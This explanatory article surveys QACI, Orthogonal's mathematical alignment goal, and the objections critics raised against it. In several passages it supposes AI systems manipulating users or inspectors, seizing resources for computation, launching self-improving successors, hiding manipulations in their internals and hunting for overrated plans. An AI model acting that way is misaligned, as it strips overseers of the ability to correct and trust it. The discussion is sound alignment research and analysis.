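# Objections to QACI, Orthogonal's Formal Alignment Goal, and Its Authors' Replies

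## What QACI asks an AI to maximise

QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval, pronounced "quashy") is a proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people want. It would give a superintelligent AI a goal that consists entirely of mathematics. The goal describes a particular person at a particular time, rather than listing human values, and defines what that person would have written back if they had received a different message. The AI then has to find an action that this hypothetical answer would rate highly.

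Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher who also writes as carado, first described QACI in late 2022. In April 2023 Leake launched Orthogonal, a European non-profit with QACI as its main agenda, and expected significant progress within "months to years". Leake and Julia Persson, a colleague at Orthogonal, turned the idea into formulas later in 2023. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, they estimate that this version has most of the critical details filled in. Leake also wrote a companion piece, *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, in which characters from an anime series build up the same mathematics and argue about it. The dialogue ends with a long list of things that might be broken. Most of the outside criticism is in the comments under these posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked forums where much alignment research first appears.

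### Why a goal made of mathematics

One way to give an AI a goal is to find its internal concept of something people care about and make the AI pursue that. Leake, writing as carado (2023), rejected this approach in May 2023 in *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, because an AI's concepts change as it learns. For example, an AI might form a concept of "person" from text and photographs, then learn far more neuroscience and physics than anyone now knows. Nothing in its new picture of the world may neatly match the old concept, so a goal that referred to that concept may now refer to something else or to nothing. Orthogonal calls such changes "ontology breaks", where an ontology is the set of things a mind takes the world to contain. A goal tied to an internal concept may also fail to carry over when the AI builds an improved version of itself.

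A mathematical expression has the same value whoever evaluates it, so Orthogonal wants a formal goal, one stated wholly in mathematics with no human words for the AI to interpret. Its test for the goal, which refers to no particular AI, is whether an oracle with unlimited computing power would take desirable actions if given it. Orthogonal describes such a goal as "eventually aligned", meaning that it is safe from some level of ability upwards, whereas a goal built on learned concepts may be safe only up to some level. The designers would still have to make sure that the system they launch is capable enough for the formal goal to be safe.

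Leake uses QACI's mathematics to point at the humans who will decide what counts as a good action, not to write morality down as an equation. Those humans can think about the matter however they normally do. The argument about shifting concepts still applies to the pointing, since a formula that needed a definition of "person" or "intention" would have the same problem. Leake therefore points at raw strings of bits, because information theory gives some guarantee that a long random string will not turn up elsewhere by chance.

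### One question and one answer

Very little has to happen in the physical world:

1. A program fills a very large file with random bits, several gigabytes of them in Leake's dialogue, and puts it on a person's computer. A long string of this kind, used as a marker to find our world and a moment in it, is a *blob*, and this one is the question blob.
2. The person has a fixed interval in which to read the file and leave an answer on the computer as another blob. Leake first suggested a day and later about a week.
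3. Only after that does anyone start the AI.

The real answer hardly matters, because the real question is noise. In the original version, the person answers anyway. In the dialogue, the person looks at the file and needs to write an answer only if it contains something readable, which in the real world it won't. The set-up only needs to have existed, with a place where a message came in and a place where a reply would have gone out.

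The mathematics then takes a universe that contains the question blob, replaces the blob's bits with those of a readable message, and follows the universe's laws forward until an answer appears. The new message is called the *counterfactual question* because nobody ever sent it. It must be exactly as long as the blob, so the opening message, something like "return a good scoring of actions", is followed by a long run of zeros. To be recognisable, the answer must carry a signature that a hash function computes from the answer and the question together. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string that is very hard to predict, so a matching signature should almost never occur by accident.

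The part of the formula called *blob location* finds a blob inside a mathematically described universe and defines what would happen if that blob were replaced. Much of the criticism of QACI is about whether blob location would pick out the right file and the right person.

### Intervals that call further intervals

Because a week is not long to work out what a superintelligence should do, Leake lets answers start new intervals. The person's answer is an expression in a formal language, which may include another call to the same procedure with a new message. A first answer could amount to "ask me again, and show me these notes". Each interval begins with the same person at the same moment, with no memory of any other interval, so only what fits into the message carries over. Leake compares this to a time loop in which copies of the person pass each other notes. In the simplest version, the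 chain stops when an answer opens with an agreed phrase such as "okay, i'm done for sure:", followed by the final piece of mathematics.

In the 2023 formalisation, the person's answer evaluates to a function that takes as inputs the current hypothesis about the universe and the question's location in it. The function can then call the next interval at the same location. Leake expects that if each call had to search for the question blob again, the chance of finding a wrong one would grow along the chain.

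The person can also do two other things. First, they can include in an answer a calculation far too large for any computer, and the next interval starts with the result on the screen. This gives them a kind of mathematical oracle, which is possible because everything happens inside a definition and no machine has to run the calculation. Second, they can branch, which means one interval can call many others with different prompts and pass all the replies to a later one for comparison. When asked what happens if the person gets hit by a truck in one of the intervals, Leake answers that, with branching, the person in a later interval can notice that an answer is missing and work from the rest.

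Leake regards QACI as an implementation of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's older idea of what a person or group would want after much more knowledge and reflection. QACI specifies this reflection as a series of one person's working weeks, joined by notes. That person decides how the reflection proceeds and when it ends.

The final output is an *action-scoring function*, which gives each possible action of the AI a score from 0 to 1. In Leake's earlier draft of the mathematics, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, the hypothetical person judged one candidate action at a time. The draft also clamped the score, so that a wrongly located "person" could not outweigh everyone else by returning an enormous value. In the 2023 version, the person returns the whole function at once, and the scores are still bounded. Leake and Persson considered having the person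 return a utility function over whole worlds, but saw no way that this would help.

### Why the interval comes before the AI

Leake objects to having an AI ask its user what to do, because a capable AI would manipulate the user, or the interface, to get whatever answer made its job easiest. The AI cannot affect an interval that ended before it existed. It doesn't write the questions either, since the opening message is fixed in advance and the person composes the later ones. The final score is thus a fixed mathematical fact, which the AI can estimate well or badly but cannot change. Leake took the idea of serving a past version of the user from PreDCA, a proposal by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy.

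The early formula could locate question-answerers anywhere in time, including the future. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* lists this among the ways the plan could go wrong, since hostile intelligences could then supply the answers. The 2023 version adds two more blobs, called observations. People make one before the question blob and the other after it, but before the AI's launch. The formula accepts a location only if the question comes before the later observation. Leake and Persson would probably fill the observations with an explanation of QACI, the AI's code, a dump of Wikipedia and a copy of a language model, which would also help identify our world among the possible ones.

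That condition is weaker than the one in the dialogue, where Leake wants the AI's own marker to come after the person's *answer*. The published formula sets no such limit on the answer and relies instead on the signature and a preference for the earliest match. The AI that people actually launch still can't reach back and manipulate the person. Another AI that arises after the counterfactual question arrives might be able to manipulate them, a possibility Leake also raises in the dialogue.

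People's values change, but QACI serves a past person and so seems to freeze theirs. Leake replies that a reasonable person, asked what they want, would ask for a world in which people can go on reflecting and changing their minds, rather than name their tastes of 2023, and that this wish is worth freezing. The reply holds up if the person does answer that way, but nothing in the mathematics makes them do so.

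### Why the AI acts only once

In most designs, an AI agent observes, acts, and observes again. Leake's post *one-shot AI delegating embedded agency and decision theory* calls such an agent a continuous AI and contrasts it with a one-shot AI, a program that outputs one action and stops. The action might be a single command for a Linux computer.

Leake prefers the one-shot kind for two reasons. First, a one-shot AI loses nothing in principle, because its single action can be "here is the code for a continuous AI; run it", and Leake thinks it will almost certainly choose something like this. Second, it is much simpler to specify. A continuous agent has to reason about a world that contains the agent itself, which raises a cluster of unsolved problems known as embedded agency. A one-shot AI can look at the world from outside and ask which string of bits, inserted there, would do best. If the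 string is a program, the AI has to work out how that program will cope with being part of the world. Leake is less sure that the AI can also be left to work out decision theory, the question of what makes a choice rational, and would leave that to the people in the hypothetical intervals.

QACI moves the hard problems out of the work humans must do before launch. But humans also give up the chance to watch the AI's first action and correct its second.

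### The score

Leake and Persson's top-level formula, simplified and with averaging as the way to combine different answers, comes to this:

```
Score(a) = sum over all α, γ and u of   P(α) × L(γ | α) × A(u | α, γ) × u(a)
```

The symbols have these meanings:

- *a* is an action the AI could take, written as a string of bits.
- *α* is a hypothesis about the universe: how it starts, and the rules by which it runs.
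- *P(α)* is the mass of that hypothesis. Mass works like probability, except that the total may come to less than 1. Here it comes from a *simplicity prior*, a distribution that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. (A line of objection known as the malign prior holds that hostile agents could exploit exactly this weighting.)
- *γ* is one way of locating the question blob and both observations inside universe *α*.
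- *L(γ | α)* is the mass of that location. It is higher when simple, fast programs can find the blobs there, and it is zero if they come in the wrong order.
- *u* is an action-scoring function that the located person might return.
- *A(u | α, γ)* is the share of that person's possible answers that evaluate to *u*.
- *u(a)* is the score, from 0 to 1, that *u* gives to the action.

The formula goes through every universe and every place in it where the blobs might be, works out what the person there would answer, and adds up the scores, weighting each answer by its mass. The shares *A* add up to 1 for each location that yields any valid answer. Leake and Persson rescale them so that a location doesn't lose weight merely because its answer was hard to find, since they want the person to be free to do long and complicated things before answering.

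Suppose only two locations matter. The right one has mass 0.03, and the person there scores action X at 0.9 and action Y at 0.2. The wrong one has mass 0.01, and whatever answers there scores X at 0 and Y at 1. X then totals 0.027 and Y totals 0.016, so the AI chooses X and the wrong location does no harm. If the wrong location had mass 0.05, Y would total 0.056 and the AI would choose Y instead. Only the ranking of actions counts, and it depends on the relative sizes of the masses, so it doesn't matter that they add up to far less than 1.

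Leake and Persson present even the averaging as provisional. They mention an alternative called Rose, a bargaining rule meant to stop scoring functions from gaining by threats against one another, and mark both options with a symbol that means "maybe define this way, but i'm not sure".

### Two separate problems

No computer could evaluate this sum, and Leake doesn't expect the AI to. The AI receives the formula, makes its best guess about which action scores highly, and outputs that action. The plan can therefore fail in two ways. The formula might point to the wrong universe, the wrong person, or the right person with a bad answer. Or the formula might be fine, but nobody manages to build an AI that pursues it. Getting an AI to pursue the goal its designers specified is known as *inner alignment*. Leake dislikes the term because it has many meanings, and asks only for an AI that does its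 best to answer a given mathematical problem and has no other goal. Such an AI would have no built-in concern for the world around it and might seize that world for computing power, so it would also need to be confined, with its one action as its only output.

In the dialogue, one character doubts that an AI could make useful guesses about such a formula. Once that doubt is answered, a second character asks what happens if the formula describes strange alien worlds instead of ours. Leake treats this as moving the goalposts. Leake's proposed rule is to solve each problem assuming the other is solved, and then combine the solutions.

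The rule is fair for most of the objections, but some involve both problems. Orthogonal claims only that its goal is *eventually* aligned, so the formula could be correct while a still fairly weak AI guesses badly about what it implies. Someone who worries about what such an AI would do in the meantime isn't switching between the two problems.

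## Whether an AI could compute the goal and be made to pursue it

To calculate QACI's score exactly, a machine would have to run every possible universe and every interval the person calls for. A commenter under Leake's dialogue asked whether the plan assumes an agent with arbitrary computing power. Leake believed a later part of the post dealt with this and asked how far the commenter had read. The commenter questioned whether it did and listed other things that seemed to need the same assumption.

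### Guessing instead of calculating

To defend the idea that the AI need only guess well, Leake asks whether Shinji, one of the dialogue's characters, is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. If the question were written as mathematics, calculating the answer would mean working through the whole history of the universe up to the room where Shinji is standing. People who know him can answer it anyway, and an AI smarter than people should do at least as well. The formula has one definite value, and the AI is unsure of it much as someone without a computer is unsure of the millionth digit of pi.

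*The formal goal is a pointer*, an April 2024 LessWrong post first titled *all we need is a pointer*, goes further. It argues that any AI that keeps improving itself will end up with a very good model of human values, whether or not it cares about them. On this view, the goal only has to point to those values, and an AI that understood the formula would see that it mostly reduces to them. A footnote adds that this might take little or no simulation. A commenter compared the pointer to the phrase "the contents of the box I see in front of me", which someone can use without knowing what is in the box.

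This is a good answer to "that's not computable", but a weaker reason to trust any particular guess. One of Leake's characters objects that people can guess about Shinji because they are human too, and the reply is that the AI could ask some humans. The first AI in the plan can't do that, because it is in a box and its only output is a single action, but its successor could. So the first AI may need very little information about the score, as long as it can write a program that will keep working out the score and then act on it. That would make the guessing easier, but the first AI would then have to solve the alignment problem for its successor.

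Such a guess can't be checked directly. Shinji can say what he was thinking about, but nobody can ask the person in a week that never happened. The closest test would be a rehearsal, in which real people spend a week answering readable questions and the AI predicts what they will write. Good predictions would be evidence about the first interval, but much weaker evidence about the thousandth, where the person is reading notes that no human has ever written. The AI could skip the steps in between if nearly every route led to the same final answer, as *The formal goal is a pointer* more or less assumes, but a one-week rehearsal can't test that assumption.

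In later comments, Leake says the AI should handle its remaining doubt by averaging each action's score across all the models of the person it considers possible, weighted by their probability, rather than acting on the most likely model alone. Suppose the most likely model has a probability of 0.4 and scores action X at 1 and action Y at 0.8, while every other model scores X at 0 and Y at 0.8. An AI that trusted its best guess would choose X, which has an expected score of 0.4. An AI that averaged would choose Y, which has an expected score of 0.8. Averaging protects against errors the AI knows it might be making, but it doesn't help when the AI is confident in a wrong model.

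### How much weight a late moment gets

The formula must also assign a weight to moments that a universe takes a very long time to reach. Leake pictures everything that exists as one program running all computations, and divides a fixed total of "realityfluid", or realness, among its steps. The shares have to shrink for the total to stay finite. Halving the share at each step would give step *n* a weight of 2^-n, but Leake and Persson use 1/(n+1)², rescaled so that the weights add up to 1.

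Before rescaling, step 1,000 gets a weight of about 10^-301 under the halving rule and about 10^-6 under the quadratic one. Between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the halving weight falls by a factor of about 10^301 and the quadratic weight by a factor of about 4.

A simplicity prior typically halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its description, so under the halving rule, each step of waiting lowers the weight as much as one extra bit does. If our universe needed 10^100 steps to reach the present, its penalty would be 10^100 bits, which would leave it with practically no weight. Under the quadratic rule, the penalty for the same wait is about 664 bits.

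Leake's justification is philosophical and draws on an essay called *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. A polynomial amount of computation corresponds to what Leake calls "doing something", while an exponential amount is like getting something out of thin air, so only things that are exponentially unlikely should count as not existing. Leake makes the universal program a quantum one for the same reason. An ordinary computer might need exponentially many steps to run a quantum universe like ours, in which case even the quadratic rule would leave us with almost no weight.

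The commenter who asked about computing power also found the choice of 1/n² arbitrary and thought it odd to tie realness to computational complexity at all. Leake anticipates the first objection by having Shinji ask why the exponent is 2 and not 1.01 or 37. The answer is that all of them work, you have to pick something, and 2 is a simple number.

All three exponents give a finite total but different relative weights. If the exponent is 2, a moment at step 10^90 outweighs one at step 10^100 by a factor of 10^20. With 1.01 the factor is about 10^10, and with 37 it is 10^370. QACI ranks actions by relative mass, so the exponent could determine whether some early impostor outweighs the real question blob. Leake has a decent argument for ruling out exponential decay, but there is little reason besides simplicity to choose 2 as the exponent.

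### The capabilities dial

Another commenter under the dialogue thought that QACI puts so many constraints on the AI that it would have to be strongly superintelligent before the plan worked at all. The commenter said a safe plan should start working gradually and have a "capabilities dial" that people turn up just far enough to end the danger from other AI projects. A moderately superhuman AI, the commenter thought, could end that danger much more easily by doing something directly with biotechnology, nanotechnology or computer security than by solving the hard problems of alignment and building a successor. The commenter expected to need to be "a LOT smarter to even begin making progress" if given the boxed AI's task.

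A commenter on carado's theory-of-change post made a similar request. Orthogonal replied that QACI now scores actions, whereas an earlier version scored whole worlds. A weaker system could therefore output something modest, such as readable advice on getting through the dangerous period, or a "textbook from the future". A stronger one might output instructions for building corrigible AI, which accepts correction from people.

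The reply answers part of the objection, since an AI no longer has to be able to remake the world before it can do anything that scores well. It still has to work out what would score well, which depends on the same hypothetical weeks as before. A weak AI might reasonably guess that a thoughtful person would welcome sound advice, but it would also have to come up with the advice, and it would struggle to write a textbook from the future.

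The designers also cannot control the AI once it is running. It outputs whatever it thinks will score highest. If it rates a page of advice at 0.6 and a self-improving successor at 0.7, it launches the successor, even if a more capable AI would have correctly rated the successor at 0.1. The person in the intervals could give low scores to anything drastic, but a weak AI could misjudge those scores too.

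Another commenter asked whether the AI could accept any action with a decent chance of saving the world, rather than search for the best one. Scores from 0 to 1 would make such a threshold easy to state. The threshold would reduce the pressure to find actions whose scores are too high, but it wouldn't favour the mild actions among those that pass.

Under *The formal goal is a pointer*, a commenter asked how to prevent a catastrophic mistake while the AI is still too weak to understand its goal but confident enough to act, noting that Leake had already raised this problem and that the list of QACI posts didn't seem to contain a solution. The post's author expected, with 60% confidence, that AIs would be more rational for their level of intelligence than humans are, but would not "stake the fate of the universe" on it. The author also suggested adapting the Hippocratic principle, roughly the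 rule that an AI should not make things worse in its user's own judgment. Nobody in the exchange supplied a version that doesn't refer directly to the user's values and beliefs, which would be needed because avoiding such references is QACI's main advantage over PreDCA.

The commenter under the theory-of-change post also wanted QACI tried on easier problems first, such as getting an AI to maximise the amount of diamond in the world. Orthogonal considers that harder than alignment, because it requires a definition of "diamond" that holds under any change in physics, whereas QACI only has to point at data. If the person in the interval wanted diamonds, QACI would produce them. This is a fair reason to skip the diamond problem, but it leaves the plan without an easier task on which an AI could fail harmlessly.

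### Making an AI pursue the score

Leake thinks the narrow kind of inner alignment that QACI needs is still hard, but better defined than getting an AI to care about the world from the start, and "thus hopefully much easier". In the 2023 formalisation, Leake and Persson cover this half of the plan in one line, describing the AI as a program that takes a scoring function and makes "a high-expected-score guess". In later comments Leake still takes this half for granted, putting the questions to a "Solomonoff-like ideal reasoner", an idealised predictor that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity.

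One reader of the theory-of-change post endorsed formally grounded proposals but asked for concrete ideas on the common hard subproblems. Orthogonal deliberately withholds such ideas on one of these, inner alignment to a formal goal. The dialogue ends with a request that people with insights into the problem get in touch privately and "definitely not publish them". Leake also took some older posts off public listings out of concern about "exfohazards", ideas that become dangerous when they spread.

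The reason for secrecy is that a method for making an AI pursue any mathematical goal would work just as well for a bad goal. Leake thinks that insights about AI help those who might build something deadly more than those trying to prevent it, and that keeping them quiet buys time. A commenter under *The formal goal is a pointer* made the related point that an AI that can guess correctly about simulated universes can also guess correctly about nanotechnology. Secrecy makes sense if the method is as powerful as QACI needs it to be, but it also means that outsiders can't tell whether Orthogonal has made any progress. Leake argues that the lack of a published solution is not much evidence of difficulty, since everyone would die soon after publication. But there would also be no published solution if nobody had any idea how to do it.

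Another commenter disputed the premise that such an AI is deadly however capable it is. The commenter argued that the danger comes from capability, so an AI too weak to deceive people or improve itself could be contained even if it pursued its goal single-mindedly. The commenter's example was ChaosGPT, a language-model agent that someone had told to destroy humanity and that achieved nothing. ChaosGPT is weak evidence about inner alignment, because it was given its goal as an instruction and wasn't built to want only that. The general point is still good, and it suggests that researchers could study small goal-pursuing systems before anyone builds a large one.

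*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard* makes a more general objection to strategies that write down an objective good enough for a superintelligence to optimise, train an AI on it, and hope the AI comes to care about nothing else. It argues that an AI that cares only about how its plans are graded will look for plans that are graded too highly, and with so many possible plans there will be some. The post also argues that training shapes a network's habits of thought rather than making the training objective its goal. Nobody has observed a mind that cares only about one such objective, and humans, the only known minds with human values, didn't get them that way.

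QACI avoids part of this problem. The AI can't tamper with a person whose interval is over, and Leake never proposed using the score as a training signal. Leake distinguishes a utility function that is intractable to compute from a reward function that is easy to train on. But nobody can calculate the score of even one action, so nobody can reward an AI for getting it right. With anything like today's training methods, developers would have to train the AI on mathematical problems they *can* check and hope that it treats QACI's formula the same way. The risk of finding overrated actions also remains, because the AI would search an enormous number of possible outputs for the one that a fixed function scores highest.

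### Whether a fixed goal can stay aligned

Roman Leventov, a researcher who commented on the theory-of-change post, rejected the idea of an "eventually aligned" goal. Leventov argued that a goal becomes misaligned whenever the world models and values of humans and AIs drift apart, and that no goal can prevent this. Even an AI's view of the foundations of mathematics could drift, and humans still disagree about those foundations. Leventov would replace the search for a permanent solution with a process that keeps aligning humans and AIs with each other, including after deployment.

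Leventov's point about the foundations of mathematics seems the weakest. Disputes about foundations mostly concern infinite sets, and QACI's formula is largely about what programs output. The person in the past interval could ask for something whose value depends on a disputed axiom, but could also avoid doing so. To handle changes in human values, QACI relies on the same person to ask for a world that leaves room for them. Leventov's point about the AI is stronger. A formula that keeps its meaning removes one way for a goal to go wrong, but it doesn't make the AI keep pursuing that formula while it learns and rewrites itself.

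Others doubted that powerful AI will have a goal in this sense. One commenter was "not at all convinced" that a generally capable system could work in the real world as a strong agent with a single coherent goal, and thought Orthogonal had done too little to justify the assumption. Orthogonal explains the absence of such agents by saying that everybody died in the worlds where someone built one without aligning it. Leventov called this an unverifiable claim about other branches of the multiverse. A commenter under the dialogue offered a more ordinary explanation, that humans may not yet have had enough computing power, experiments and research time to build one.

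The 2023 dialogue applies the same reasoning to language models, which it describes as about as impressive as AI can get "short of something that kills everyone". By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that take skilled people many hours, so the claim greatly underestimated how capable AI could become without killing everyone. Leake's argument, however, was about coherent agents strong enough to determine the future. No such agent has taken over, but that doesn't confirm the argument, since nobody would be around to see it fail.

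### Finding QACI inside an AI

One suggestion is to get the definition from an AI's own concepts. It draws on work on *natural latents*, which gives conditions that guarantee a concept in one agent's model of the world will translate into another's. The theorems still hold if the conditions are only approximately met. If QACI were a natural concept in this sense, an English description might be enough to pick it out. Developers would search a powerful AI's internals for whatever the description (plus some simulation code) refers to, and then point the AI's values at it.

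Leake replied that being fully formal is more or less the whole point of QACI. An informal definition leaves gaps, and a superintelligence could fill them with whatever values make its job easiest. Once the proposal was clearer, Leake had two main worries:

- The developers might need very good timing. They would have to pause the AI after it had formed the concept, but before it had begun optimising hard enough to kill them or to plant something in its internals that manipulates whoever looks.
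- Otherwise they would need an AI powerful enough to have a good concept of QACI, yet corrigible enough not to use that power to seize resources for its own reasoning.

Both worries assume that only a dangerously capable model would have a good enough concept of QACI, but a fairly weak model might already represent it in some form. Leake replies that current AIs are a poor guide to powerful optimisers, which won't passively let people inspect them. The suggestion is also incomplete, because nobody in the exchange showed that QACI meets the conditions of the theorems. Leake was more open to having today's AIs help write the formal version, but usually responds to such ideas by asking whether people have tried doing it by hand first, since "we've barely tried".

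Leake also considered telling a superintelligence to obey a weaker AI that understands QACI informally. That would either leave too many gaps again or require the superintelligence to be corrigible, in which case, Leake asks, why not make it corrigible to a human and ignore QACI?

The formula is valuable only if inner alignment succeeds, meaning that someone finds a way to make an AI pursue an arbitrary mathematical goal. It could then matter a great deal, because Orthogonal expects the same method to kill everyone if it is used with the wrong formula. If researchers learn only how to make an AI accept correction, they can do without QACI, at least at first. If they learn neither, even a perfect formula has no effect, because no AI is trying to maximise it. Partial success could be as bad as complete failure, since an AI that pursues a high score and, to a small degree, something else would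 still choose the one action that everything afterwards depends on.

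## Whether the mathematics finds the right human, and whether that human's answer suffices

Even an AI that pursued its score perfectly would go wrong if the formula identified the wrong person, or if the right person's answer wasn't good enough.

### Taking a blob out of a world and putting another in

Leake introduces blob location with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change by fixed rules. In a five-by-five grid whose third row begins alive, dead, alive, alive, those four cells hold the blob 1011, with 1 for alive and 0 for dead. A program *f* splits the grid into the blob and everything else, here the other 21 cells, which is called τ (tau). A program *g* does the reverse and builds a grid from τ and any four-bit blob.

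If *g* receives 0010 and the same τ, it produces a grid that differs from the original only in those four cells. Given that grid, *f* must return 0010 and τ. This must hold for all 16 possible blobs, so *f* can't ignore the grid and always return 1011.

A more complicated *f* could read four other cells and flip a fixed pattern of bits to turn them into 1011. That passes the round trip, but *f* then has to contain the pattern. Four bits add very little to its length, which is why the blob is gigabytes of random data instead. The pattern would then be as long as the file, and a simplicity prior gives such a program practically no weight.

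Simplified, Leake and Persson's formula for the mass of one location is:

```
Mass = sum over f and g of   K(f, g | ξ) × δ(ω) × average over b' of [ S(ω, g(b', τ)) / T(f, g, b') ]
```

- *K(f, g | ξ)* is the simplicity of the two programs taken together, so material they share counts once. ξ (xi) is information that several searches can use.
- *ω* is the world-state in which *f* finds the blob, and *δ(ω)* is the weight of that moment in the stretch of time being searched.
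- *b'* is a replacement blob, and the average runs over every blob of the right length.
- *S* measures how much past the original world and the rebuilt one have in common. It looks for earlier states from which both could have followed.
- *T* is the number of steps the two programs take to run.

The size of τ carries no penalty, since otherwise every location would be penalized for a description of the rest of the universe. In the definition of simplicity that Leake and Persson sketch, each extra bit of program divides the weight by four, while doubling the running time halves it. Five extra bits therefore reduce the weight about as much as running a thousand times longer.

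### How the formula narrows the search

A commenter under the formalisation post saw no purpose in cryptographic signing. The developers know the question blob but can't know in advance what the hypothetical person would reply, so they can't specify the reply in the formula and need a signature to identify it. Without one, the formula would return whatever counted as an answer and was easiest to find. Leake and Persson set the signature's length at 2^31 bits, about 268 megabytes, and think that if this isn't enough, something is fundamentally wrong with the scheme.

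That length overstates the protection. The question blob is random and has no short description, but the hash function that produces the signature does have one. A search program could take an unsigned text beside some blank memory and calculate the missing signature. This would add only the hash function's description to the program's length, perhaps a few thousand bits instead of 2^31. Making the hash slow to compute hardly helps, because *f* already has to process an entire world-state. Leake and Persson say they might later add a formal check that the search programs aren't computing the hash. Even without that check, a few thousand bits is a heavy penalty, and a properly signed answer, where it exists, should easily outweigh stray text.

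The formula also favors early answers. For each pair of programs, it keeps only the matching moment with the highest weight, and weight falls with time. The main aim is to keep out answers that hostile AIs plant later. A different pair of programs can still match a later moment, so the total will include some later answers, though early ones should dominate it.

The two observation blobs narrow down where the question can be. The formula finds the first observation, then searches its future for both the question and the second observation. It requires the second observation to be in the question's future more than the other way around, which Leake calls "a bit hacky". It uses this requirement because blob location returns the closest match going forward, so it can't search for the question in the second observation's past.

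The shared information ξ might describe how to read a certain laptop's memory out of the laws of physics. If that description took 1,000 bits, four separate searches would need 4,000 bits for it. With ξ, they need only 1,000 in total, plus a date and a memory range for each search. This favours finding the question and the answer in the same way. Leake decided against letting ξ draw on the observations, because the programs could then return the observations as constants without finding them in the world.

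### Files instead of gliders and diamonds

Under the theory-of-change post, a commenter asked how the post relates to the essay *Finding gliders in the game of life*. A glider is a small pattern that moves across the game's grid, and the essay is about recognising one in a mind or world where things are represented in unfamiliar terms. Orthogonal agreed that alignment probably requires some robust way to point at things in the real world. But it thought gliders and strawberries, like diamonds, were incredibly complicated to point at, and doubted that success with them would lead to a solution. It expected pointing to a unique piece of data to depend less on the physics.

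The reply is convincing about finding the file. Nobody has to decide what counts as a file, because any program that extracts the right bits works. But QACI also depends on what would have happened if the bits had been different, and that involves the computer, the room and the person.

### Whether a unique string fixes the counterfactual

A unique string helps *f* find the file, but the counterfactual depends on *g*. A real file leaves traces, such as a copy in working memory and a checksum that the disk uses to detect errors. If *g* changes only the bits on the disk, the computer may report a damaged file, or show the person the old noise from memory. Another *g* might change too much, for example by also flipping a cell in the far corner of the grid whenever the new blob starts with 0, with *f* flipping it back. Both kinds of *g* can pass the round trip. Leake admits that the round trip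 leaves the programs a lot of freedom, "perhaps too much", and adds the shared-past term to restrict it.

That term is no use in the Game of Life. The rules are deterministic, so a starting grid has only one history, and an edited grid will normally not appear in it. The term is more promising in a quantum universe, where Leake and Persson expect world-states to correspond to branches of a many-worlds history. If a quantum process generates the random bits, in some branches it happens to produce the readable message. The disk, the memory and the checksum all agree in those branches, because the message came from the generator.

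It is less clear that the formula would select such a branch. To produce one exactly, *g* would have to alter every physical trace the file has left since its creation. A crude edit to the disk is far simpler to describe, but it has less past in common with the real world. The formula weighs simplicity against shared past, and which counts for more is an open question. Researchers could test this in a small simulated world with random branching, where they could check every counterfactual directly.

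Leake raised a related problem in *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*. That draft worked out how to extract the real answer, then used the same method in the counterfactual worlds, where it would usually return "garbage". Leake hoped the cases that worked would add up to a signal. The 2023 version searches again for a signed answer in each counterfactual world, so the person can save the reply in a different folder or a day later. This largely fixes the problem for the answer, but the question's side still depends on *g*.

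### When the formula finds the wrong place by accident

Leake separates "naive" mislocations, which happen by chance, from adversarial ones, in which an agent causes the formula to find the wrong thing. The naive kind includes "Boltzmann blobs", copies of the string that random fluctuations produce somewhere in a vast universe. Leake hopes these are not a huge problem, because their scores should be noise.

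To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the right location has mass 0.3, and the person there scores a good action at 0.9 and a bad one at 0.1. Random decoys have the other 0.7 of the mass, and their scores average 0.5 for both actions. The good action totals 0.27 + 0.35 = 0.62 and the bad one 0.03 + 0.35 = 0.38, so the good action wins even though the decoys have more than twice the mass.

The decoys lose because their scores, on average, favor neither action. If they averaged 0.4 on the good action and 0.8 on the bad one, the good action would total 0.55 and the bad one 0.59, so the bad action would win. Decoys from similar simple programs might well favor the same action.

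The AI also chooses among every possible action, not just two, and some bad action may score highly with the decoys by luck. Many independent decoys would average this luck out. With the first set of figures, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, requires roughly three equally weighted decoys for each bit in the action, or about three million for a program of a million bits. Nobody knows whether there would be that many real decoys, or whether they would be independent enough.

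The rescaling that avoids penalizing hard-to-find answers also makes accidents worse. A wrong location for the question, where a signed answer appears only by an unlikely coincidence, counts as much as one where a person reliably replies. The signature can't filter out wrong questions, and in the dialogue Leake relies on the hope that locating the question is already selective enough.

Leake has suggested several ways to reduce the noise. Scoring functions could have a limited number of votes to spread over the actions, or extreme ratings could count as less probable. In *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, the person compares two actions at a time, once in each order, and agreement between the two comparisons is evidence of a real preference. This would expose a decoy that always picks the first option, but not one that consistently prefers something worthless.

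### A restatement posted to invite corrections

One critic restated QACI on LessWrong, citing Cunningham's Law, the adage that the best way to get a right answer online is to post a wrong one. In this version, the designers give an honourable person a rock engraved with a 2,048-bit key and imagine "a bajillion" copies of that person working in sequence. An ideal reasoner predicts what the sequence would say, and the designers ask it for a reward function and train an AI on the result.

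Leake replied that the key must be about a gigabyte, because the counterfactual message has to fit in its place. Leake also said that the number of copies is not fixed in advance, because the person in each interval decides whether to start another, and that the AI should average over its models of the person rather than settle on one before choosing an action.

The critic suspected that it would be safer to pick one hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and do what the person in it wants. If 5% of the probability were on hypotheses with hostile answers, the AI would have a 95% chance of following a benign one, whereas averaging lets the hostile 5% influence every choice. Averaging looks better against accidents. With the decoy figures above, random picking would follow the right person only 30% of the time, while averaging would choose the good action every time. The critic's method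 has more appeal when the wrong hypotheses all favor the same action.

The critic also asked what happens if no action has the highest score. In the 2023 formula the set of actions is finite, so at least one always does. A more serious question was about the language in which the person writes answers. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently expressive formal language can't define truth for its own sentences. If an answer can evaluate any answer, including itself, the person could write "one minus the value of this answer", which has no consistent value when the result has to be a whole number. The designers could avoid this by numbering the intervals and letting answers evaluate only those from lower-numbered intervals. This would limit the length of the chain of intervals, though the limit could be enormous.

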